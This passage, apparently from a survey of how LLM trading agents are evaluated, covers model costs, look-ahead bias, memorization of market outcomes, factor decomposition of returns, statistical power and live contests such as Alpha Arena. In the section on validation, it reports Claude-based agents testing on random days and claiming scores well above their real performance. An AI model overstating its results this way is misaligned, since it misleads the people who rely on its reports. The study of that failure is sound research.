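Extra data adds to these figures. Robinhood's most expensive feed costs $30 a month, which would take another 3.6% a year from a $10,000 account. Failed requests also cost money. Qu and Chen found that one of their agents used more reasoning than any other, mostly because it kept retrying after badly formatted answers.

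The strategy with the 6-point advantage and a capacity of $4.5 million would therefore also need an account of at least about $15,000 to break even if it ran on a seven-agent system costing $504 a year. An agent with the 0.7-point advantage of JPMorgan's best backtest would need an account of $18,000 to $72,000 to cover the seven-agent model bill alone.

Developers can often pay for more reasoning in the hope of better decisions. Chen and Wang tested whether this works by having three inexpensive models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, rank the same 100 US stocks on each of 241 days in 2024. A fixed rule bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten, and held each position for five days. Everything except the amount of reasoning stayed the same. They gave each model three kinds of input: price and volume data, news, and news with the company names removed.

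None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain from a small amount of extra reasoning. Six estimates were positive and three negative, but the test was far too weak to settle whether the extra reasoning helps. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.25 bp a day (about 0.6 percentage points a year) worthwhile, but their data could reliably detect only gains of at least 6 to 19 bp a day (about 16 to 48 percentage points a year), which very few changes to a trading system produce.

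The models were also rerun several times on a smaller set of 48 days. On news without company names, extra reasoning made DeepSeek's results worse in all three runs, by an average of 9 bp a day. This might be a real effect, but the three runs cover the same market days, and the same comparison over the full year showed a gain of 1.4 bp a day. With GPT and Gemini, extra reasoning helped in some runs and hurt in others.

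The extra reasoning cost very little. For GPT on price and volume data, it added less than 40 cents over the year, and a gain of 0.25 bp a day, worth about $60 on a $10,000 account, would easily cover that. Trading costs were much larger. The fixed rule could trade up to 80% of the account's value per day, which at 10 bp per dollar traded costs up to 8 bp a day, or about 20 percentage points a year. Of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison, 13 lost money on average after trading costs.

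In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's decisions add more profit than they cost, counting the model's reasoning, tool use and retrieval of stored information as costs. Their software, TradeLens, reconstructs an agent's trades from its records and logs, then attributes the profits and costs to causes such as which assets the agent chose and when it traded.

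The analysis covered different models, account sizes, trading frequencies and system designs. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its assets poorly, while GLM-4.7 lost money by timing its trades badly. The other three factors mattered only because they increased or reduced the value of the agent's timing. A larger account makes the model's bill a smaller share of the account, but it also loses more dollars if the agent's decisions lose money.

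## Information from the future in backtests of language models

An agent can pay realistic costs and still earn simulated returns that no trader could have earned, because some of its decisions used information that didn't exist yet. Researchers call this look-ahead. Corrections for the number of trials don't detect it, which is why the strategy that Gençay planted passed them.

Information from the future can enter a backtest of a language model in two ways. The data may contain it, as in a backtest of any trading program, or the model may have learned from its training text what happened during the test period. Careful data handling can fix the first problem, but nobody has a complete fix for the second.

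### When the news came out

Many backtests match news to prices by date. If a company reports its earnings at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes, the database puts the headline in the same row as that day's closing price. The simulated agent then reads the news and buys at a price that traders set before the news came out.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much information from the future inflated a backtest, using rta-bench-1, a benchmark that records the minute each headline came out. A simple rule bought a stock for one day after a headline about an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and bet against it after a miss or a cut. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 bp per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded at closing prices. It lost 6.7 bp per trade when Wang replayed the headlines by the minute and filled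 orders at the next market open.

The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 bp per trade in the first version and lost 8.3 bp in the second. Without them, the first version would have lost about 16 bp per trade. Earnings news is especially prone to this error because companies often report after the close.

The false profit depends on the stale price as well as the early headline. Wang also let two LLM agents read the evening's headlines before deciding, but filled their orders at the next morning's opening price, which already reflected the news. Their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower on average than without the early headlines (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9), so the leak didn't measurably help them.

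### Revised figures and surviving companies

Economic figures also come out after the period they describe. Nobody knows on 31 March how much the economy grew from January to March, and the government later revises its first estimate. A database that keeps only the latest version gives the agent a number that no trader had at the time. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) avoided this in *The Memorization Problem*, a study of what language models recall, by using the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's archive of first estimates for figures such as economic growth.

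Restated company accounts cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues describe a version specific to LLM agents, many of which keep written notes on past trades. If a developer reruns a backtest without clearing the notes, the agent may start with a summary of how its trades turned out.

The list of stocks can also contain information from the future. Gençay's list left out companies that had failed, and a list of today's largest companies also leaves out those that shrank. Investors call this survivorship bias. Wang's benchmark has this bias because its 56 stocks are large US companies as of 2026. The table compares holding all 56 in equal amounts with holding an S&P 500 fund.

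| Period | S&P 500 fund | The 56 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% |
| 2026, to 11 November | +12.1% | +11.4% |

An agent that picked at random from this list in 2020 would have beaten the market by about 23 percentage points on average. The advantage disappears in 2026, when the list and the test period coincide.

A rule for choosing stocks can also bring information from the future into a backtest. Xu and colleagues point out that the developers of FinCon, an LLM trading system, included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. Nobody could have known in advance which stocks would get that much coverage, and big price movements attract coverage. The effect on FinCon's returns is unknown. To avoid survivorship bias, a backtest has to use the list of stocks as it stood on each simulated date and keep the companies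 that later failed, including their final losses.

### Validation on random days

An agent that builds its own prediction model can also create a leak itself. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave Claude-based agents futures data and asked them to train a model that ranks futures contracts by their return over the next 20 trading days. The three work at Everesteer, a company that runs a prediction platform for AI agents. Each agent set aside some of its training data to test its model and reported a score. The researchers then scored the model on later years.

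The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put everything in the right order and about 0 if they are useless. Real scores were typically around 0.11. In 28 runs, the agent set aside random days for testing, and in 26 of those it claimed a score more than 0.2 above the real one. In another 115 runs, it tested on days kept in time order, and the median claim was 0.009 below the real score.

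Choosing test days at random fails because neighbouring days have almost the same answer. The 20-day returns starting on a Monday and on the next day share 19 of their 20 days. If Tuesday is a test day and Monday is a training day, the model has practically seen Tuesday's answer. The standard remedy is to test on a later period and leave the days just before it out of training, so that no training return overlaps the test period.

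Better models made this mistake less often. Across seven of the study's ten prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 set aside random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 and Fable 5.1 in 0. When the prompt required a gap between training and test days, no claim exceeded the real score by more than 0.049.

### What models remember

Even when the data in a backtest is perfect, the language model may already know what happened next. It learns from text written up to its training cutoff, which describes events along with their consequences. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the stock went up or down that day. They told the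 model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

They repeated the question for the companies and dates in a sample of 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. In about 23% of cases, the model gave "up" and "down" a combined probability of at least 95%, and in about 42% it put almost all of its probability on "unknown". For 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the combined probability never reached 0.01%.

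Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could recall exact numbers. They asked it for the closing value of the S&P 500 on each trading day. Its average error was 0.6% for dates from 1990 to September 2023 and 16.9% for dates after its training cutoff. When they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it identified the right year 98% of the time and the exact date 47% of the time.

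Wang ran a similar test on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, giving it no data and asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows. For 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55), which is not reliably different from zero. The intervals barely overlap, so the model very probably remembered the 2022 moves. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

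A low score on a recall test doesn't prove that the model never learned the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe any such test as a lower bound on what the model remembers, because another question may bring out more. For example, GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's monthly price changes right 73% of the time with no help, and 84% of the time when the question included the previous two month-end prices. With the same help, it was right 56% of the time after its training cutoff, though that period covered only ten months.

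### Does memory raise returns?

A model can remember a period without using that memory when it trades. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast stocks from the same data with and without the stocks' names, and the names didn't improve its forecasts.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, running on GPT-4o. They used two half-year periods, one in 2021, within the model's training data, and one in late 2024, after its training cutoff. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods, about 13.8% in the first and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' total returns were between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem) lower in the second.

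This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two periods with the same market return can still differ in which stocks rose and how volatile prices were. Xu and colleagues note that a drop after the cutoff can't by itself show that memory caused it. All five agents also used the same model and the same two periods, so this is closer to one comparison than to five.

Li and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs, for instance by replacing prices with random ones or removing news events. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had memorized answers, but an agent that recommends buying almost everything would rarely change its answer either.

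Their most direct experiment deliberately gave two small models the answers by training them further on data about 30 large US stocks from 2020 to 2022, then testing them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. It fell by about a fifth on data from outside the training set. This shows that memorized outcomes can produce impressive scores, though market data is far less concentrated in ordinary training text.

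Gao and colleagues tested for the effect without a second period. They had Llama rate each headline as good, neutral or bad for the stock, and checked whether the ratings predicted the next day's return better when the model remembered that day. When the model recalled nothing, a one-step better rating went with a 0.14 percentage point higher return. When it was fully confident in its recall of the direction, the return was 0.30 points higher (t-statistic of the difference: 3.64). Memory may not explain all of this difference, because the days a model remembers best are often days of major company news, when headlines may predict returns better anyway.

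The ratings also worked in 2024, which the model couldn't have remembered. A one-step better rating then went with a 0.44 point higher return, *more* than in the earlier years. The model therefore had some real ability to read headlines, and memory inflated its apparent skill on top of that. (These returns are before trading costs, which would be high for a strategy that trades daily.)

In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. Given only the ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the stock's reaction 59.2% of the time before its training cutoff and 53.3% of the time after it. An agent based on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 bp per announcement before its cutoff when given the company's name, and lost 25.5 bp after the cutoff. The 32.6 bp gain was the largest among many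 combinations of model and setting, so selection probably inflates it.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to "use only information from before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o such an instruction and asked whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% of quarters after it. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its real training cutoff, but there were at most six of these, and a coin flip would often do as badly on so few.

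An instruction to ignore later events fails because it changes only the prompt, while the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters. The model may also be unable to separate its knowledge from its judgment. When it rates the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market, for example, what it learned about the 2008 crash may affect the rating, even if the crash never comes up in its reasoning.

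If a model is told to ignore everything after 2010 and its accuracy drops, the drop doesn't prove that the instruction worked. The model might be imitating a forecaster from 2010 while still knowing the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of such instructions lets a researcher work out what a model without the later knowledge would have predicted. They reach the same conclusion about training a model to forget, unless someone can inspect its internals. Tasks whose answer doesn't depend on later events, such as extracting names or reported numbers from a document, are mostly safe.

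### Hiding names and dates

Another remedy is to disguise the test period. Jeon's *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* describes BlindTrade, a system that removes ticker symbols and company names before four LLM agents score the stocks. From January to 1 August 2025 it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, with a spread of ±0.22 across 20 random seeds. That spread does not include market luck, which alone would give a seven-month Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.3. In a longer test that included 2024, the system did worse in steadily rising markets.

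Text is hard to anonymise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening remarks on earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft on every one of their calls, and for Apple it also named the right quarter and year 93% of the time. It identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, in the first quarter of 2018, from a masked speech that mentioned production bottlenecks, a large order and a retail division.

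Wang's earnings study scanned 4,830 disguised prompts and found no ticker symbols, company names or dates. The Ethan Allen speech would have passed the same scan. Numbers are probably easier to disguise than text. Bencsik and colleagues converted their futures data into ranked groups and hid the instruments and dates, but they didn't test whether a model could still recognise a period from the numbers.

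Masking also removes information that an honest forecaster would use, such as what the company sells. If an agent does worse with names hidden, it could be because it can no longer recall what happened to the company or because it lacks this other information. But in 2023, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin found that a model traded better on headlines from its training period when they hid the company names, apparently because its general impressions of the companies had interfered with its reading of the headlines.

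### Testing only after the training cutoff

Holding back a past year of data, a common practice, doesn't stop a model from using what it learned about that year in training. Quant-Arena, for example, keeps its 2024 data out of the agents' search, but a model released in 2026 was probably trained on text about which stocks and industries did well in 2024. It may favour them when it writes a strategy, even if it is given no prices from that year. The same year can still be a fair test for Llama 3.3, whose training data ends before 2024. Xu and colleagues therefore want researchers to recheck every reused test period for each new model.

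The most reliable remedy is to test only on dates after the model's cutoff. StockBench, a benchmark in which agents trade stocks using prices, company accounts and news, does this. But the test then covers only a few months of one market, and over four months, luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.7. The newest models have the shortest records. Wang's 2026 data run to 11 November, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was trained on data up to June 2026, so it has less than five months of data after its cutoff.

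Some researchers report a long backtest as their main result and add a short test after the model's training cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that passing the short test proves little. Suppose an agent predicts the direction of a stock correctly 60% of the time in the long backtest, entirely from memory, and then makes 50 predictions after its cutoff. With no skill, it would get at least 60% of those right about one time in ten. If the later data are good enough to settle the question, they should be the main result.

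Outsiders also can't verify a developer's stated cutoff. The release date is safer, because a fixed model can't have learned about anything that happened after its release. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) uses a held-out period that starts after the release of every model it tests. Its researchers also committed to a written plan before they began developing on earlier data. Testing after release still isn't enough for an LLM agent whose search tool can return articles from after the simulated date.

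### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before 2015 could be backtested on the following ten years without having seen them in training. This would allow a long test without removing company names from the data. According to Gao and colleagues, Bryan Kelly and three co-authors have trained a model of this kind with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text filtered by date.

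That is about a seventeenth of the size of Llama 3.3 70B, itself an older model. If such a small model predicted returns well, that would show that a model can do so without remembering them, but its failure would tell us little about a much stronger commercial agent. Training is also expensive, and a ten-year test would ideally need a new model for each year, since a trader in 2024 would know about 2023. The approach also depends on accurate dates. If a website updated a 2014 article in 2019 but kept the original date, the later text would get into training data that was meant to stop earlier.

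### Replacing the future with random data

A developer can test directly whether a simulator leaks information from the future. In Wang's check, the developer picks a cut day in a finished run, replaces every later price and headline with random ones, and replays the model's recorded replies. If anything the agent saw up to the cut changes, even by one character, the simulator has a leak. The check takes very little compute because it doesn't call the model again.

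Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks in 12 recorded runs. The leaks included headlines matched by date, the next day's return and a four-hour time-zone error. The check missed 12 leaks when the cut days were at fixed points in each period. The agents traded only every fifth day, and in the 2026 runs none of the cuts fell on a trading decision, so the check missed leaks that lasted a single day. When Wang moved the cuts to the agents' decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

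However, the check misses some information from the future. It relies on the dates in the data, so a revised figure filed under its original date would pass. It doesn't test how the developer chose the stocks, so Wang's own runs pass despite the survivorship bias in the list. It also can't detect model memory, because the replayed replies already contain whatever the model had memorized.

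## Separating skill from market exposure and luck

A backtest can include realistic trading costs, use no future data and still make an unskilled agent look good. Stocks rise in most years, so an agent that buys them at random will usually make money. A researcher has to work out how much of the return anyone could have earned by holding the market or following a well-known investing style, and whether the rest is too large to be luck.

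### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a known style, and alpha is the part left over. The usual way to separate them is to fit a regression to the agent's daily returns:

Agent's return − risk-free rate = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The four factors are returns that an investor could earn without any skill. In rta-bench-1, Wang's benchmark of trading agents, the market factor is the return on an S&P 500 fund minus the return on Treasury bills. Size is the return on small companies minus the S&P 500 fund's return, and growth is the return on the Nasdaq-100 minus the same fund's return. For momentum, Wang ranks the benchmark's stocks by their return from six months ago to one month ago, and subtracts the later return of the bottom third from that of the top third.

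Each b is an exposure. If an agent tends to gain an extra 0.8% on days when the market factor is one percentage point higher, its market exposure, or beta, is 0.8. The regression finds the four exposures that best fit all the days together.

Suppose an agent earned 15% in a year when Treasury bills paid 4% and an S&P 500 fund returned 14%. The agent beat the risk-free rate by 11 percentage points.

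| Factor | Agent's exposure | Factor's return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.8 | 10% | 8.0 points |
| Size | −0.1 | −3% | 0.3 points |
| Growth | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Momentum | 0.2 | 4% | 0.8 points |

The exposures account for 10.6 of the 11 points, which leaves an alpha of 0.4. The developer could truthfully say that the agent beat the market by a point, but an investor could have earned 0.6 of that point by holding a little more in growth stocks and recent winners.

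Even the 0.4 may be luck, because the standard error of alpha after one year is about 7 points if the unexplained returns have a volatility of 7% a year.

Alpha also depends on which factors the researcher includes. If the researcher had left out the growth factor, some of the 1.5 points attributed to it would have counted as alpha. The regression assumes that exposures stay fixed, so an agent that moves in and out of stocks at the wrong times gets a lower alpha even if it picks good stocks.

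### Comparing decisions with random ones

A year of trading produces only one yearly return, but it can contain hundreds of decisions. Wang compares each of them with a null, a version of the same decision made without skill:

1. Take one decision, such as buying a chipmaker on 3 March, and measure how much the stock beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days.
2. Replace the chipmaker with a random other stock from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade.
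3. Do the same for every decision in the run and average the results.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the agent's percentile among the random versions. An agent with no skill will be at the 50th percentile on average.

Comparing agents' picks with random stocks removes a bias that comparing them with an index fund doesn't. In rta-bench-1, the stocks that agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% over the next 20 trading days (t-statistic 2.8), but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%, because of the survivorship bias in Wang's list, so beating the fund doesn't by itself show skill. The random stocks come from the same list, so they have the same advantage.

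However, the agent gets no credit for choosing the right sector or the right day, since the random versions copy both.

### What rta-bench-1 found

Wang tested six models over three periods: the rising market of 2026 (2 January to 11 November), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After every fifth market close, the agent received a summary of the market and its holdings, along with price indicators and up to three recent headlines for each stock. It could hold up to ten stocks and couldn't bet against any. Orders filled at the next open, with costs deducted.

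The study includes 91 runs, 48 with names and dates hidden and 43 with real ones. The table shows the average return of the hidden-name runs.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
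| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, mostly because they held a lot of cash. On an average day that year, only 44% of their money was in stocks. In 2020 their timing was poor. They had 69% in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The trend-following rule did far better, but it was the best of five textbook rules that Wang tried, so some of its lead is probably luck.

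None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. If the runs were independent and had no skill, about four or five would have had t-statistics beyond ±2 by luck. But many runs used the same model in the same period, so they provide much less evidence than 91 independent tests. Each run is also weak evidence on its own, because the median standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year.

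The average over all runs is a better test, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang concludes that the agents' stock choices added nothing and may have lost them money. Some of the shortfall may come from poor timing in 2020 rather than poor choices, and the interval is probably too narrow, because all six models traded the same three periods. But the result makes it unlikely that these agents shared a useful edge.

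In the median run, market exposure accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute sizes of its components. A run whose return consisted of 14 points from the market and −4 points of alpha would also score 78%, because 14 is 78% of 14 + 4.

The decisions were no better than random. The runs averaged the 54th percentile of their random versions. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, so 54 is consistent with the 50 expected by chance. When Wang kept each run's daily portfolio weights but swapped the holdings for random stocks from the same sector, the runs were at the 48th percentile.

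Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Four of the six models were within 1.8 points of each other. That average gap between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points per run, so it would take roughly 40 runs of each model to reliably rank two that differ by 2 points, and the ranking would apply only to that period.

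News had little measurable effect on returns. The five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with positive headlines, but such headlines barely predicted which stocks would beat the market over the following five trading days (rank correlation 0.004). When Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines, returns changed by −0.3 points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines changed them by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). These intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from news. The worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines, though not with another company's headlines.

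Changing the prompt mostly changed exposure. In a pilot with three models, four risk rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average and helped in eight of nine pairs of runs. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna and two seeds, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant. An instruction to keep 30% in cash gained 11.9 points in 2022 and lost 21.4 in 2020. A developer who tested it only on 2022 would have thought the agent was much better.

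The study's main runs used one prompt, with no tools or long-term memory, and the models ranged from very small to mid-size, so stronger models or better-designed agents might do better. The Claude models had only one seed per period. The benchmark's 56 stocks, all large US companies, are also among the hardest to profit from, because so many investors follow them. Wang points out that an agent with private data or a tested signal would be a different system.

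### Chinese stocks and stronger models

KTD-Fin tests stronger models in a different market. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade the stocks of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The agents received only price and volume data, with names and dates hidden. To check whether models could still recognize the data, Zhu and colleagues gave it to ten models and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best model both named the stock within five guesses and placed the date within seven trading days in only 1.5% of cases.

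Their decomposition works differently from Wang's. For each day, they run a regression across all the stocks in the index to estimate the return associated with each of nine style traits, such as volatility or recent momentum. They multiply those returns by the traits of the agent's holdings to get the style part of the agent's return. The market part is what the stocks earned in common, and the remainder is selection alpha.

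| Model | Total return | Market part | Style part | Selection alpha | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
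| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

(The total return is that of the median run. The three parts are averages over runs and seem to leave out compounding, so they don't add up to the total.)

The index returned 36.9%. Five of the ten models beat it, Qwen3.6-Plus by 48 points, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and barely. The models that beat the index did so mainly through style, by holding volatile stocks that had recently risen. This was a good period for style bets, since 14 of 18 conventional machine-learning models also beat the index.

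Zhu and colleagues treat the style part as passive. An agent that moved into a style just before its returns rose would arguably have skill, but this method would count the gain as style because it updates the exposures every day. Wang's fixed exposures would count much of that gain as alpha. A leaderboard that reports alpha therefore needs to state which method it used.

Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for alpha. If the unexplained returns had a volatility of 10% a year, the standard error over the whole period would be about 15 points, and the top six models' alphas would all be consistent with zero. The bottom four models probably did pick badly, but they also traded the most. The decomposition doesn't separate out trading costs, so if the returns are after costs, the costs count against selection alpha. At the benchmark's average rate of 10 bp per dollar traded, costs would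 lower those four models' alphas by 16 to 22 points. Adding costs back would also lift Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus to about 6 or 7 points above zero, still within the margin of error.

### How long a record has to be

The t-statistic is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

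With eleven years of data, the measured t-statistic will average about 2, so about half of such strategies will fall short of statistical significance. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. *Notes on the Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2021) gives the number of years needed as c ÷ (Sharpe ratio)², where c is 3.86 for a power of 50% and 7.87 for 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

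| True Sharpe ratio | Years for 50% power | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A small advantage over a benchmark can take even longer to detect. JPMorgan's best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year. If the gap between their yearly returns had a volatility of 3%, that advantage would take about 73 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

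The minimum track record length answers a related question: given the Sharpe ratio that a strategy has already shown, is its record long enough to conclude that the true ratio is above some threshold? Bailey and López de Prado get it by solving the formula for the probabilistic Sharpe ratio for the number of returns. With the same symbols as before and a confidence level of 95%:

Minimum number of returns = 1 + (1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² ÷ 4) × (1.645 ÷ (SR − SR*))²

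*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the length of track record needed to show that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. If daily returns are normally distributed, this is 10.8 years for a measured yearly ratio of 0.5, 2.7 years for 1, and about eight months for 2. Showing that a measured ratio of 2 reflects a true ratio above 1 also takes 2.7 years. Occasional large losses increase the time needed. With monthly returns, showing a true ratio above 1 from a measured ratio of 2 takes 3.2 years if returns are normal, but 5.0 years if they have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

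After a search, the threshold should be the one from the deflated Sharpe ratio instead of zero.

### More bets, less waiting

Skill can be detected sooner in a strategy that makes many independent bets. Suppose an agent wins 52% of its bets, and each bet gains or loses the same amount. The average gain per bet is 4% of the stake, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 100%, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes (2 ÷ 0.04)², or 2,500 bets. That takes 50 years at 50 bets a year, but only about a year at ten per trading day.

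The bets have to be different. An agent that buys ten chipmakers on the same morning has made little more than one bet, because the stocks will mostly move together. Wang therefore treats decisions made on the same day as one cluster when calculating t-statistics.

Scoring individual decisions also makes better use of a short record. The 9,101 buys and sells in rta-bench-1 had an average five-day result of −0.10% relative to the market, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. This interval rules out an average edge of 0.2% per decision, whereas a single run's yearly return could not rule out even a large alpha. But more bets mean more trading, and each bet has to earn more than its trading costs.

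### Failing the test is not proof of no skill

Suppose an agent has a true alpha of 3% a year, more than most fund managers achieve. With the 7.2-point standard error of a typical rta-bench-1 run, it has only about a 6% chance of a significant positive result after one year. A reader who took "not significant" to mean "no skill" would be wrong the other 94% of the time. Low statistical power is probably also why Gençay's test rejected trend following.

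Statisticians call this a type II error, or missed discovery. Alpha Architect, an investment research firm, gives the example of an investor who decides not to invest with Warren Buffett because he seems past his best. López de Prado and colleagues list ignoring statistical power among the five common errors in using the Sharpe ratio.

A test that fails to find alpha should therefore be reported with the size of the effect it could have detected. An interval for alpha from −1% to +1% a year is good evidence that an agent has no useful edge, while one from −14% to +14% is compatible with a brilliant agent or a terrible one. In the meantime, an investor can hold an index fund, which is worth holding even without alpha.

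## Live trading contests and real-money records

In a live contest, agents trade as events happen, with real or simulated money, so no future information can leak in, even when they search the web freely. The agents in *AI-Trader* (2025), a benchmark covering three markets, get no prepared data and have to find everything with software tools.

Nobody can rerun a live contest to see whether the same agent wins again, because each day happens only once. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) object to live contests for this reason in *AlphaForgeBench*. They also found that models often make different trades when given identical data twice, even with the randomness setting at zero. Instead of running a live contest, they have models write trading strategies as code, which they test on past prices. Anyone can repeat that test, but the model may have learned about the period in training.

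Selection bias also affects live contests, since people mostly hear about the winner. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The operator also decides when a season starts and ends.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules. Every two or three minutes, a model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could then bet on a rise or a fall, hold, or close a position. It traded on a public exchange, paid fees, and could borrow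 to enlarge its positions.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of 22%, and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances from Nof1's founder that imply losses of 42% to 59% instead. By either set of figures, the six accounts together lost more than a quarter of their money.

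The result depended heavily on the end date. The table combines these final returns with earlier figures from *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, and Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*.

| Date | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | over +100% | over +100% |
| 31 October | +48% | +31% |
| 3 November | +5% | +22% |

If the season had ended on 31 October, the winner would have been different. Nof1 announced the end date while the season was still running, so it probably didn't choose the date to favor a particular result.

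*Zero alpha* also compares the models with simulated traders who made random bets on the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and trading frequency. In the simulation, run around 27 October, about 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model. But Alpha Arena had six models, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

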